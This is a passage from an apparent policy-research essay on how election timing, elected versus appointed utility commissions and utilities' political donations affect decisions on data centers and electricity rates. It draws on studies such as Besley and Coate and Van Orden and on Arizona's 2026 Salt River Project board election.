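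Older voters changed the electorate much more. They were about 35 percent of voters in presidential elections, and their share was 8 to 16 points higher in special elections. School referendums were 10 to 18 percentage points less likely to pass in special elections in California, Ohio and Wisconsin, but 15 points more likely in Texas. Texas freezes school property taxes for homeowners at 65, so older homeowners there can vote for a new school without raising their own school taxes. The evidence on passage rates is weaker than the evidence on who votes, because districts choose when to hold a referendum and may pick a date that suits the proposal.

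Teachers earn more in off-cycle districts even though they cast few of the votes. Kogan and colleagues suggest that older voters, few of whom have children at school, may not watch the board closely or may rely on the union's endorsements. Their data also leave out spouses, friends and anyone else the union persuaded. If either suggestion is right, a group with few voters of its own can gain from low turnout, provided that the people who do vote trust it or aren't paying attention. That would make the theory more relevant to AI firms than the number of members' votes suggests.

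### Cities, counties and the laws that moved their elections

More groups compete for influence in a city than in a school district. In *Off-Cycle and Off Center*, Dynes, Hartney and Hayes (2021) studied 1,600 large American cities and found that off-cycle elections weaken the link between policy and residents' views only on issues where an active group wants something different from the typical resident. City employees are their example of such a group. In more conservative cities, governments elected off-cycle spend more on city workers than residents would prefer.

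De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw followed cities and counties that changed their election dates and found no substantial effect on total spending, the number of public employees or their average pay. This result and a finding that off-cycle elections raise spending on city workers can both be right. If off-cycle elections raised that spending by 3 percent in 30 cities out of 100 and had no effect in the other 70, the average effect would be 0.9 percent, which is hard to tell from zero.

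They also looked at building permits, which is the closest any of these studies comes to data centers. Moving to on-cycle elections didn't change the number of apartments that cities permitted, or apartments' share of new housing. Permits should have fallen after the switch if low turnout generally favored developers, and risen if it favored homeowners. The two groups may roughly cancel each other out, or election dates may not matter much to either. An apartment block is also much smaller than a data center and tends to attract different opponents, so this result is only a hint about data centers.

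Until 2015 only four states required on-cycle city elections, held on the same day as state or federal ones. Since then Arizona, California, Nevada, New York, Virginia and West Virginia have passed laws moving local elections on-cycle, according to Hajnal and colleagues. Most other states still prohibit on-cycle city elections.

California's law, passed in 2015, forced most of its local governments to hold their elections on the same dates as statewide ones. According to UC San Diego, about 604,000 more people voted in Los Angeles's March 2020 primary, held with the presidential primary, than in its stand-alone primary of March 2015. New York's law covers most town and county offices but not city offices, because the state constitution sets the dates of city elections. Town boards decide many rezonings in New York, so the law could show whether higher turnout changes decisions about data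 centers, but it is too new to have produced much evidence.

Hajnal and colleagues compared on-cycle and off-cycle voters in three surveys, one of them covering 11,000 California voters, and found few significant differences in knowledge of local affairs, although opponents of these laws often say that on-cycle voters know less. The surveys can't show what happens to the same person when the date changes. Records of 78,000 local candidates did show that incumbents lose some of their advantage after a switch to on-cycle dates. If the new voters were simply picking familiar names, one would expect that advantage to grow.

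### Which voters could help AI firms

In Anzia's theory, an off-cycle city election helps whichever group is strongest in town, which could be a union, a chamber of commerce or a developers' association. In practice, public employees have usually been stronger than people expect. In FutureEd's *Teacher Unions and the Influence of Special Interests in Local Elections*, Anzia says that nobody is surprised that chambers, realtors and developers are active in local politics, but many people don't realize how active firefighters are.

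The owner of a data center would have to find its voters among people who gain from the project:

- **Building trades unions.** These unions want the construction work and know how to get members to the polls. But construction workers travel to jobs, and a union's members may live in six counties when only one is voting. In one sample of California school districts, only about half of the employees lived in the district they worked for, and the proportion for construction crews is probably lower. Kogan and colleagues wanted to count building trades members among the voters in their elections but couldn't get the data.
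- **Landowners.** A farmer who could sell 300 acres to a developer has a very strong reason to vote in any election. There may be only five such families in a county, though, so they matter mainly where land carries extra votes.
- **Chambers of commerce and local contractors.** These have members in most towns and often want construction. School board candidates name business groups as influential far less often than they name unions, which may say more about schools than about zoning.
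- **Public employees.** Teachers, police officers and firefighters are the groups for which the evidence is best. They have a reason to like data centers, since property taxes help to pay their salaries. Nobody seems to have tested whether their unions support candidates who favor data centers.

In a zoning fight, a developer could easily do worse at low turnout, because opponents vote too. Anzia notes that homeowners can offset an organized group's advantage, and those near a proposed data center often oppose it. Older voters on fixed incomes may also resent higher electricity bills, though they might welcome a project that kept their property taxes down. Two Democrats won seats in Georgia's off-cycle commission election in 2025, which shows at least that an off-cycle date doesn't guarantee a result friendly to a utility.

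Firms without members can also try to gain votes by paying for campaigning. If canvassing and advertising cost $100 for each additional supporter who votes, a developer could add 3,000 votes for $300,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data center. Separate research examines whether such spending changes regulators' decisions. But a visible campaign by outsiders can also mobilize opponents, and an election in Arizona shows how this might happen.

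### The Salt River Project election of April 2026

The Salt River Project (SRP) is an Arizona utility that sells electricity to about 1.2 million customers around Phoenix. Landowners elect its board, which approves major contracts and sets customers' rates in place of a state commission. SRP expects to need twice as much generating capacity within a decade, in a region that attracts many data centers.

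Under SRP's *2026 Election Fact Sheet*, landowners must be registered Arizona voters to vote, and someone acting for a family trust that owns land can vote too. In the contests weighted by acreage, five acres carry five votes and half an acre carries half a vote. Only the two at-large board seats give each landowner one vote. Since a company can't register to vote, a developer with 200 acres of data centers can't cast the 200 votes that a farmer with the same acreage can.

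About 7,500 people voted in each of the two previous elections, according to ABC15's *Chris Dobson likely to be named SRP president, unofficial election results show*. Turnout in 2022 was so low that the three winners of council seats in one division, who appear to have been unopposed, received between 11 and 13 acre-votes each (SRP, *2022 Official Election Results Summary*, 2022). An owner of 15 acres could have outvoted all of their supporters.

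Two slates competed in 2026. One, which called itself the clean energy team, accused the existing majority of being too eager to build gas plants, raise rates and embrace data centers. Its supporters included the actress Jane Fonda's climate committee, the Democratic women's group Arizona List and the labor group Worker Power, according to Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026). Turning Point Action, a conservative group best known for mobilizing young Trump supporters, and Arizonans for Responsible Growth, a pro-business committee, supported the other slate. Construction firms and data center developers backed that slate's candidates for president and vice president, Newsday (2026) reported.

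The official count, in SRP's *Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), was 37,367 voters, about five times as many as in 2024. They held 9,534 acre-votes between them, about 11 percent of the eligible acreage. The date hadn't changed, and the election was still in April. The totals for the contested offices were:

| Office | How votes count | Clean energy candidate | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
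| President | By acre | Sandra Kennedy, 4,019 | Christopher Dobson, 5,442 |
| Vice president | By acre | Casey Clowes, 3,551 | Barry Paceley, 4,568 |
| At-large seat 12 | By landowner | Krista O'Brien, 23,496 | Rusty Kennedy, 12,251 |
| At-large seat 14 | By landowner | Kathy Mohr-Almeida, 23,165 | Kelly Cooper, 12,581 |
| Division 4 | By acre | Lupe Conchas, 77 | Leslie Williams, 53 |
| Division 6 | By acre | Ken Clark, 783 | Nicholas Vanderwey, 530 |
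| Division 8 | By acre | Melissa Harlan, 903 | Nina Mullins, 702 |

The clean energy slate won all five contested board seats. Two incumbents from the other side, Paul Rovey and Mark Pace, had no opponents. The clean energy side now had an 8–6 majority on the board, but its rivals kept the presidency, which controls the agenda. Roll calls in SRP's minutes show that the president also votes, so a strict party-line vote would be 8–7.

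Acreage weighting probably decided the presidency. Clean energy candidates won about 65 percent of the vote in contests where each landowner's vote counted equally, but Kennedy won only 42 percent of the acre-votes for president. If the same people backed the same slate in both kinds of contest, the average clean energy voter had about 0.17 acres and the average opponent about 0.44. Some of the gap may be due to the candidates themselves. *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short* (Arizona Capitol Times) quotes the head of the state's solar industry association calling Dobson a moderate who had developed wind projects on his own land.

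Higher turnout reduces the influence of a mobilized group of a given size. If a union or company had brought 3,000 supporters to the polls, they would have cast 40 percent of about 7,500 ballots in 2024, but 8 percent of 37,367 in 2026. This calculation applies to the at-large seats. In the acreage contests, 3,000 average voters would have held only about 765 acre-votes, which 77 people with ten acres each could have matched. Under SRP's rules, landowners can therefore be a more useful ally than a union many times their size, and they remain useful when turnout is high.

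Turning Point Action's turnout drive, which began in the summer of 2025, may have brought out some new voters who opposed the group. The consultant Chuck Coughlin told Arizona Capitol Times that the group's messages on cost and reliability were good, but that Turning Point itself became the issue and brought out people who had never voted in an SRP election. Turning Point's Tyler Bowyer instead pointed to the wins for president and vice president as proof that its turnout methods worked. Rising bills and anger about data centers would probably have raised turnout anyway, and it isn't possible to tell from one election how much each cause contributed.

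The latest election isn't a clean test of what AI firms can do with low turnout either, because turnout wasn't low. We might learn more from the two earlier elections by comparing how the boards chosen by 7,500 voters treated data centers with how the new board treats them.

### What would settle the question

The laws that moved local elections offer the best opportunity for a study, because researchers can use them as Anzia used the Texas law. A researcher could list every data center proposal that came before councils and county boards in California or New York, and record approvals, tax breaks and the conditions attached to each project. The study would then compare how decisions changed after places moved their election dates with how they changed in places that didn't. Most places have had only a few proposals, so the study might need to cover several states. It would also need good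 comparison places, because data centers became much more controversial over the same years.

Researchers could also match lists of workers to voter files to find out who votes. Kogan and colleagues were able to count teachers because states license them. Many states also license electricians, and a union or utility could supply its own membership or payroll list if it wanted to. The matches would show whether the building trades make up 1 percent of a typical off-cycle electorate or 10 percent.

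SRP is due to hold another utility board election in April 2028. If turnout falls back towards 7,500 and the clean energy majority disappears, that would suggest the majority depended on unusual attention. The contracts the board signs with data centers before then would be better evidence, especially if their terms differ from those the old majority accepted.

In the zoning comparison, fewer data center approvals once more people vote would mean the off-cycle date had been helping developers or their allies, and more approvals would mean it had been helping the neighbors.

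## Does it matter whether utility regulators are elected or appointed

It isn't obvious that elected commissions should decide differently from appointed ones. A governor who appoints commissioners also faces voters, and has much the same reason as an elected commissioner to keep electricity cheap. In the simplest models of democracy, both kinds of commission do what the typical voter wants, as Besley (2002) points out in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*.

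Most studies before 1990 found no difference in prices between states with elected and appointed regulators. Later studies tend to find that elected commissioners keep household bills somewhat lower. But this research is mostly about the general level of prices, while the main dispute over data centers is about which customers pay for new plants and lines.

### How a separate election could weaken the industry

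*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003), the full article behind Besley's summary, uses a model to explain why the two methods might differ. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state has 1,000 voters. Fifty are stakeholders in the utility, such as employees and shareholders, who gain from high prices. The other 950 are ordinary customers. All 1,000 voters also care about how much the government taxes and spends.

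1. If the governor appoints the regulator, each party's candidate for governor comes with a position on spending and a position on utilities, and voters have one vote for the whole bundle.
2. A customer who would save $60 a year under a tougher regulator still votes on taxes and schools. A stakeholder with thousands of dollars at risk may switch parties over utilities alone.
3. A party that promises a tough regulator therefore gains almost no customers and could lose 50 stakeholders. Both parties choose candidates who will appoint someone friendly to the industry, and the industry wins whoever becomes governor, although 95 percent of voters would prefer the opposite.
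4. If voters elect the regulator separately, utilities are the only issue in that race. Customers outnumber stakeholders by 19 to 1, so both parties nominate someone who sides with customers.

Besley and Coate then let the industry give money to campaigns in their model, and the conclusion is the same. The industry may not have to spend anything. If one party opposed the industry, the industry would fund the other, and when both parties know this, neither opposes it. A researcher searching contribution records would then find no contributions, even though the threat of them had decided the policy.

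The model covers the views regulators hold when they take office, but not what might change those views later. Besley and Coate warn that the hope of a future job in the industry could change them. Guerriero (2009), in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, objects that the argument fails if a firm can bribe officials after they are chosen. In his own model, elected officials work harder to uncover a utility's true costs, provided that voters reward them for it, which leaves the company less room to overcharge.

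A separate election also helps only if people choose commissioners for their views on regulation. Costello (2020), in *Should the Governor Appoint PRC Commissioners?*, thinks most voters follow party labels, which would let all the issues the separate election was meant to exclude influence the choice again. In Montana, where voters choose commissioners by district, the Montana Environmental Information Center opposes a move to appointment. But it complains that the legislature has drawn the districts so that unqualified candidates need only win their primary, where turnout is normally far lower than in the general election.

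### What happened to household prices

Besley and Coate tested their argument on electricity prices from 1960 to 1997, in the 40 or so states that kept the same selection method throughout. They controlled for each state's production costs, economy and population. Households in states with elected commissioners paid about 0.6 cents less per kilowatt-hour. For a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that is $60 at 1992 prices (around $140 today), or roughly 7 percent of a typical bill at the time. The results for commercial and industrial customers were weaker. Elected commissioners were also less likely to pass changes in the utility's costs on to customers.

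Because none of these states changed its method, the test compares one set of states with another, and any other lasting difference between them could explain the gap. Guerriero found, in data on 49 states from 1970 to 1997, that states were more likely to elect commissioners when cheaper ways of generating power were available. States that elect commissioners may therefore have cheap power for other reasons. When he allowed for this, elected commissioners were still associated with significantly lower prices, as were elected judges, who hear appeals against commission decisions. He also cites two later studies of individual rate cases that support Besley and Coate.

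States that switched methods would make a better test, since each can be compared before and after the change. Six states switched between 1960 and 1997, and the number electing commissioners fell from fourteen to eleven. But these cases are hard to use. Florida went from elected to appointed commissioners in January 1979, during a surge in fuel prices, so either the switch or fuel prices could have caused a later rise in bills. Texas did not regulate electric utilities at all until 1976, so there is no earlier regulation to compare.

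The older studies reached a different conclusion. Costello's 1984 review of the early evidence, which Besley quotes, concluded that the selection method probably made little difference to the average customer. *The selection of public utility commissioners* (Boyes and McDowell, 1989) reported that a great many studies had found no effect on rate levels.

One of the most detailed studies, Primeaux and Mann's *A Seemingly Unrelated Regression Analysis of Regulator Selection and Electricity Prices* (1984), compared bills under elected and appointed commissioners. It covered about 70 private utilities in each of three years and seven typical monthly bills, from a small household's to a large factory's. In 1967, three of the seven bills were significantly lower under appointed commissioners. In 1973, three were significantly higher under appointed commissioners, including the largest factory's,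 which was about 12 percent higher. The other 15 comparisons, including all seven from 1979, showed no statistically significant difference.

These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 14 of the utilities were in states with elected commissioners, nearly all of them in the South. Four of the 14 were in Florida, which Primeaux and Mann still counted as elected in 1979 because rate decisions lag. For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month that year, they estimated that bills were $1.46 higher under appointed commissioners, with a standard error of $2.03. Besley and Coate's gap is about $3 in 1979 dollars. The $1.46 estimate is compatible with both no effect and an effect of that size, so the two studies don't really conflict.

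Comparing current bills is even less informative. News From The States lists average monthly bills of almost $200 in Hawaii and Maryland and $187 in Connecticut, which all appoint their commissioners, compared with $183 in Alabama and $109 in Montana, which elect theirs. Hawaii burns a lot of imported oil and Alabama uses a lot of air conditioning, and both matter far more than a 7 percent effect.

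Parinandi and Hitt (2018), in *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners*, studied Arizona's elected commission. Its commissioners set prices more favorable to customers when inflation rose and when citizens complained more. Parinandi and Hitt found no effect from lobbying by the industry or other groups. This is fairly good evidence that elected commissioners respond to voters' anger, but the study has no appointed commission for comparison, and its data may have missed some lobbying. It also leaves open whether commissioners were pandering by setting prices lower than customers' long-run interests required.

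Appointed officials may respond to complaints as well. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that well-meaning regulators make bad decisions to keep interest groups from criticizing them. California's governor appoints its commission, which cut the allowed return on equity of every major electric and gas utility in the state in December 2025. S&P Global reports that in March 2026, amid growing concern about bills, the commission cut a smaller company's allowed return from 10 to 9.75 percent. California's allowed returns are still above the national average.

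### Whether investors make customers pay later

If elected commissioners hold down utilities' profits, lenders and shareholders may demand higher returns. Besley cites a study by John Formby and two colleagues, which found that from 1979 to 1983 utilities had lower bond ratings in states with elected commissioners. A lower rating usually means a higher interest rate. S&P Global tells investors that, other things equal, an elected commission carries more risk, because a candidate who seems open to raising utility rates is unlikely to be popular.

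Ratings made for investors don't always support this. Costello reports that in a 2016 assessment by Regulatory Research Associates, which rates states for investors, three of the eight states rated above average had elected commissions, compared with one of the eight rated below average. If the selection method made no difference, one would expect about two in each group.

Financing costs would also have to rise a lot to cancel a saving of 7 percent. The hypothetical utility used earlier needs $86 million a year in revenue and has $300 million of invested capital earning 9 percent. A 7 percent cut in revenue saves customers about $6 million a year. The return on all its capital would have to rise from 9 to 11 percent to cancel that saving, which is more than a slightly worse bond rating would add.

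Underinvestment is the more serious worry. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997 in states with elected commissioners, which suggests that utilities there spent less on their networks. Besley calls this evidence suggestive, and hurricanes may explain some of the difference, since many of these states are in the South. Guerriero thinks a state might sensibly choose appointment when it needs a lot of new investment, because investors have less reason to fear that appointed regulators will cut prices once the plant is built.

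Data centers have put many states in that position. But commissioners might be able to trim returns without scaring off investors. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, found that the returns commissions allow are well above several measures of the cost of capital, and that the excess costs American consumers an average of about $7 billion a year. Forty states appoint their commissioners, so much of this excess must occur under appointed commissioners. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that raising the return on equity by one percentage point leads utilities to own 2 to 4 percent more capital, so high returns do bring investment, including some that customers may not need.

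### New Mexico and Alabama change their methods

New Mexico created a five-member elected commission in 1996. In November 2020, 56 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment to replace it with three members appointed by the governor, according to the Associated Press (2021). The change took effect in January 2023. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, a seven-member committee now nominates candidates, the governor chooses among them with the state senate's consent, and commissioners serve six-year terms instead of four-year terms. No more than two of the three may belong to the same party.

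The case for the amendment was mostly about competence. Costello, who had worked for state commissions for more than 28 years, argued that New Mexico's elected commissioners had too often been unqualified and were so widely distrusted that the legislature kept telling the commission what to do. He thought either method could lead to capture, because a governor may reward the interest groups that supported the campaign, and an election may reflect those groups more than the public.

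The new system had trouble at first. The governor picked three people from a list of nine, but one resigned the day before the first meeting because he lacked the required educational qualifications, according to NM Political Report (2023). A grid analyst from Sandia National Laboratories replaced him. Another appointee, Patrick O'Connell, had worked for the state's largest electric utility and then for an environmental group, according to the New Mexico Governor's Office. Researchers who count former industry employees as a sign of capture would have to decide how to classify him.

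Appointed commissions also seem to spend more on staff and pay. Mixon (2001), in *The Impact of Agency Costs on Regulator Compensation*, found signs of this and interpreted it as officials looking after their own comfort. Some of that money may be well spent, though, because commission staff have to check a utility's forecast when it says it needs a new plant for data centers.

Alabama's legislature tried to end elections for the state's Public Service Commission in 2026. A House committee fast-tracked a bill that would have let the governor appoint all three commissioners, despite concerns about corporate influence, but it lacked support in the state senate and died. The legislature then rewrote another bill that had originally required regular rate hearings. News From The States' *Gov. Kay Ivey signs bill giving governor more control over PSC* (2026) reports that the resulting law expands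 the commission from three members to seven, with the governor appointing the four new ones, and bars formal rate hearings until 2029. Even then, either a new secretary of energy or five of the seven commissioners must ask for one. The law, which the legislature named the *Power to the People Act*, also temporarily freezes base rates.

Even before this, "elected" described Alabama's commissioners only loosely. According to the findings in the Alabama Legislature's *Reported Substitute for HB392* (2026), the governor had initially appointed every sitting commissioner, presumably to fill vacancies. An incumbent who then wins a little-noticed election owes the seat largely to the governor, and a study that classifies Alabama as an elected state would miss this.

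### Which customers pay for data centers

Nearly all these studies treat a low price as good for customers. That is reasonable when the conflict is between customers and shareholders. With data centers, the conflict is often between two groups of customers, and a low price for the largest one can mean a higher price for households. The 1973 figures suggest that elected commissioners may have favored big factories with low rates, which would look friendly to consumers in the old studies but would now benefit AI firms.

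The most relevant evidence comes from telephone regulation. Quast (2006), in *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones?*, compared two prices that state commissions set. One was the monthly price households paid for a local line, which voters could see. The other was the price rival companies paid to lease the wire running to a customer's premises. Hardly any voter had heard of this second price, and the established phone companies wanted it to be high.

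In 117 lease-price decisions from 1996 to 2004, elected commissions with Democratic majorities set the price almost $2 higher than appointed ones with Democratic majorities. The average price was about $16. Among commissions with Republican majorities, the selection method made little difference. Household prices tended to be lower under elected commissions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quast suggests that elected Democrats, who had annoyed the phone companies by keeping household prices down, could compensate them with a higher lease price, which voters would not notice.

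This would be a serious problem for Besley and Coate's argument, because electing regulators separately would protect customers only on the part of the bill they can see. But the evidence is thin, because elected commissions made only about a fifth of the 117 decisions, and those with Democratic majorities made even fewer. Quast offers another explanation, that elected commissioners are more likely to be career politicians.

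Much of the decision about who pays for a data center is as obscure as the lease price was. For example, Burgess (2026) reports in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities in rate cases are setting the price per kilowatt-hour by dividing updated costs by older, lower sales.

Suppose the hypothetical utility, which needs $86 million and sells 860 million kilowatt-hours at 10 cents, gains a data center that buys another 215 million and adds $15 million in costs. If the commission uses updated costs and sales, the average price falls to 9.4 cents. If it updates the costs but uses the old sales figure, the price rises to 11.7 cents and the company collects about $25 million more than it needs. A commissioner could win an election by promising to cut the return on equity and then approve a price based on the old sales figure, and very few voters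 would know.

Data centers are no longer obscure, which may be the main difference from telephone leases. Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (2026) reports that Republicans held the vast majority of elected commission seats at the start of 2026. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas* reports that members of the new Democratic majority on Georgia's commission plan to challenge gas plants meant for data centers. If Quast's explanation is right, the decisions to watch are how they divide costs among customers in less publicized cases.

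State commissions, whether elected or appointed, also control only part of the bill. In much of the country, regional grid operators hold auctions for reserve power, known as capacity. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) reports that the price in PJM, the largest such market, rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, mainly because of demand from data centers. Jacobs (2026) argues in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* that no single agency, state or federal, has the authority to keep all these costs off household bills.

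Under a PJM proposal, large new customers that don't supply their own capacity would have their power cut when the grid is under stress, starting in June 2027. States would decide which customers cover any compensation for the data centers (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). Pennsylvania's appointed commission agreed in September to consider rates, returns on equity and power cuts for large customers together (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*).

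None of the ten states that elect utility commissioners is in PJM, so studies that compare recent bills will probably make elected commissions look better than they are. Households in PJM states such as Illinois and Maryland pay capacity prices set at auction, while most utilities in the ten states own their power plants and recover the cost in rate cases.

### Comparisons that would help

A better study would examine commissions' decisions instead of customers' bills. For every large-load tariff and every plant a commission approved for data centers since about 2023, a researcher could record how much of the cost falls on the new customer, how long the customer must keep paying if it leaves, and which year's sales the commission used to set rates. Comparing only states where utilities own their plants would remove most of the effect of the auctions. It would support Quast if elected commissions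 did better for households on the headline rate increase but no better on these terms. If they did better on both, Besley and Coate's model would apply to data centers.

There may be too few cases for a firm answer. Only nine elected commissions set rates for private electric utilities, and some have not yet decided a large-load tariff. New Mexico, which switched from an elected to an appointed commission in 2023, could provide a before-and-after comparison. A researcher could compare the share of each requested rate increase that the commission granted before and after the switch, then do the same for neighboring states over the same years to allow for inflation. Alabama will be less useful because its rate freeze and its new appointees arrived together, so their effects will be hard to separate.

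## Does political money or a future job buy regulatory decisions

Stigler thought industries get favorable regulation in return for votes and campaign money, and Besley and Coate warned that the hope of a job in the industry could change a regulator's views. Researchers have tested the effect of money much more than that of jobs, mostly in utilities and other long-regulated industries. The most relevant test found that commissions allowed utilities higher profits after a change in federal law let the companies give more political money. But it covers only 250 decisions, and a similar study of insurance companies found no gain.

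Utilities donated $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle, according to Van Orden's *Power Play*. Comparing utilities that give with utilities that don't can't show whether the money influences decisions, because a utility may give most where politicians already like it, which would make the money look more effective than it is. It may also give most where it expects a bad ruling, which would make the money look useless. A better test needs a rule change unrelated to how any one commission was treating its utilities.

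### The repeal that let utilities give

In the early 1930s, 19 holding companies owned 90 percent of the American electricity industry. Congress broke them up with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The act also barred the holding companies it regulated from giving company money to any campaign, even a state one. Holding companies that operated in only one state or one connected region were generally exempt.

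Congress repealed the act in 2005, mainly to allow mergers. Whether the formerly regulated companies could give company money to candidates or parties then depended on state law, which allowed it in 30 states and prohibited it in the other 20. Utilities in all 50 states could run political action committees, which pass on donations from employees and shareholders, so the repeal added a second source of money in the 30 states.

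Van Orden (2022), in *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, used this to estimate what the extra freedom was worth:

effect = (change in allowed return on equity in the 30 states) − (change in the 20 states)

Suppose allowed returns fell from 11 to 10 percent in the 20 states and from 11 to 10.45 percent in the other 30. The effect would be the difference between the two declines, 0.45 percentage points. Subtracting the second decline removes anything that affected the whole country, such as the long fall in interest rates.

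The data cover 250 rate decisions from 2000 to 2015, all for companies the 1935 act had regulated, with 164 in the 30 states and 86 in the 20. Van Orden also controlled for which party ran the state, the local economy and each company's stock market risk. After the repeal, allowed returns in the 30 states were about 0.45 percentage points higher than the comparison predicts. Allowed returns in the two groups had moved together before 2005, and the estimated gap was positive in every year afterward.

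For a utility with $10 billion of invested capital, half of it equity, 0.45 points is worth $22.5 million a year to shareholders. Customers pay somewhat more than that, because rates also cover the income tax on the profit. If the utility invests another $10 billion to serve data centers, with the same share of equity, the 0.45 points would be worth a total of $45 million a year.

Commissions can easily make a difference of this size without anyone noticing. In one California case, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric asked for a return of 12 percent and the state's consumer advocate proposed 8.49 percent, both using standard financial models. The commission allowed 10.25 percent, almost exactly halfway between.

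Nearly all of the effect came in states with Democratic governors, where allowed returns rose by about 0.69 percentage points, compared with 0.09 under Republicans. Utilities' gifts to state parties rose by about $171,000 a year, of which $120,000 went to Democrats. Van Orden explains this with a model by the political economist James Snyder, in which a company gains nothing by paying politicians who already agree with it and so pays those who mildly disagree. Commissions under Republican governors allowed higher returns on average anyway, 10.32 percent compared with 10.16 under Democrats.

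The money seems to influence regulators through the politicians who control their appointments. When Van Orden excluded states that elect their commissioners, the estimated effect rose to 0.55 points. *Power Play*, a later version of the study, found an effect of about half a point where the legislature helps choose commissioners and none elsewhere. This fits Besley and Coate's argument that electing regulators separately protects customers, although the data included too few elected commissions to study on their own.

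### Problems with the 800 percent return

In the first version, Van Orden calculates that utilities earned an 800 percent return on their gifts. The calculation assumes an average utility with $2 billion of capital, half of it equity, so an extra 0.45 points of return on equity adds $4.5 million a year in profit. Utilities had a rate case about every three years, and in that time they gave state parties about $500,000 more than they otherwise would have. Each extra dollar therefore brought in $9, a gain of 800 percent.

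But this compares one year of extra profit with three years of gifts. Three years of profit would be $13.5 million, or $27 per dollar of gifts. *Power Play* puts the extra profit at about $4 million a year and the extra gifts, to parties and candidates together, at $46,000 a year, or $87 per dollar. Between the two versions, the estimated profit barely changed, while the estimated gifts fell by almost three quarters.

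Returns this high are a reason for doubt. If a dollar reliably brought back $87, utilities should have kept giving more until the next dollar brought back much less. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues raised the same puzzle in 2003 when they asked why there is so little money in American politics. Legal limits or fear of bad publicity may hold utilities back, or the gifts may not be what moved the commissions.

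State limits on gifts offer a way to check. Some of the 30 states let companies give parties as much as they like, and others cap the amount. If money moves decisions, allowed returns should have risen most where gifts rose most. Van Orden's first version estimated these changes after the repeal:

| State law on company gifts to parties | Gifts to Democratic parties, per year | Gifts to Republican parties, per year | Allowed return on equity |
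|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +$218,000 | +$108,000 | +0.41 points |
| Capped | +$37,000 | −$36,000 | +0.47 points |

Total gifts to parties hardly changed in the capped states, yet allowed returns rose at least as much there as in the states without limits. A possible explanation is that utilities in the capped states moved money from Republicans to Democrats, and the effect on returns came under Democratic governors. The estimate for capped states is also very imprecise, with a margin of error of about half a point. In *Power Play*, allowed returns clearly rose only in the states without limits, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

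Exempt companies provide another check because the repeal did not change the rules for them. If it caused the rise in returns, theirs should not have risen. Van Orden dropped this comparison in the first version because exempt companies' returns in the 30 states were already rising before 2005. In *Power Play*, exempt companies in those states did not systematically get higher returns after the repeal, which supports the main result. But they did start giving more political money, which the law had always allowed. Something else in those states may have been increasing political giving, or, as Van Orden suggests, exempt companies may have been keeping up with their rivals.

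The main estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.83 points, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. So company gifts probably raised allowed returns somewhat, but by less than 0.45 points.

### Why insurers seem to have gained nothing

State regulators also oversee insurance companies. Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) studied how insurers fared when states changed their campaign finance laws. According to Van Orden's summary, insurers didn't get more favorable regulation when they could legally donate more.

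Both results could be right, because utilities and insurers are in different positions. A rate case covers one utility, which keeps the whole gain from a favorable decision. Insurers compete, so one that wins permission to charge more may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and when a rule would help all insurers, each has a reason to leave the political spending to the others. An insurer can also threaten to stop selling policies in a state whose rules it dislikes, whereas a utility can't move its power lines and so has more reason to rely on politicians.

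The methods differ too. Legislators may change campaign finance law in response to a scandal that also changes how regulators behave. The federal repeal avoids this problem because Congress wasn't thinking about state commissions and hardly anyone at the time discussed its effect on political giving. But when a study relies on one national date, the repeal's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes around 2005, such as the wave of utility mergers that followed. *Power Play* does get similar results when it compares utilities with the same parent company.

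Other studies also have conflicting results. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) found no link between a state's campaign finance law and the returns its commission allowed, though Van Orden objects that they overlooked the 1935 act. Separate studies of telecommunications and health care found that companies that donated more got more favorable decisions. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied nuclear power companies and concluded that large donations led to lighter monitoring by signaling that a company was ready to fight its regulator. In that account, a donation is partly a threat, and it might influence an agency even if the politician who receives it never mentions the company.

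### High profits without capture

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that customers overpay by $7 billion a year, though other assumptions give figures from $3 billion to $11 billion. Over three decades, the returns that commissions allowed were 1 to 5 percentage points higher than a standard financial model's estimates of what shareholders require. Returns this generous make it natural to suspect that utilities have captured the commissions.

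On Carpenter and Moss's test, though, high returns establish at most that decisions differ from the public interest. They don't show that the industry caused the difference, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis discuss several other causes:

- **Timing.** Utilities choose when to start most rate cases. They file sooner when their costs of capital have gone up and put off filing when those costs have fallen, so allowed returns rise faster than they fall. This is the industry's own doing, but it requires no influence over commissioners.
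- **Habit.** Commissions often round returns to whole numbers.
- **Weak staffing.** A commission with few financial experts finds it hard to challenge a utility's models.
- **Politics.** Commissions tend to allow higher returns when wholesale energy costs are low, perhaps because bills don't rise much and few customers complain.

Commissions also allow lower returns when the parties argue a case to the end instead of settling. This could be because settlements favor utilities or because the cases that settle are different to begin with.

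Company gifts can account for only part of the excess. Van Orden's later estimate of 0.4 points, even if exactly right, is only 8 to 40 percent of a gap of 1 to 5 points. Commissions in the 20 states that prohibited these gifts also allowed generous returns, averaging 10.39 percent between 2000 and 2015 in Van Orden's data, compared with 10.13 percent in the other 30 states.

### Jobs after the commission

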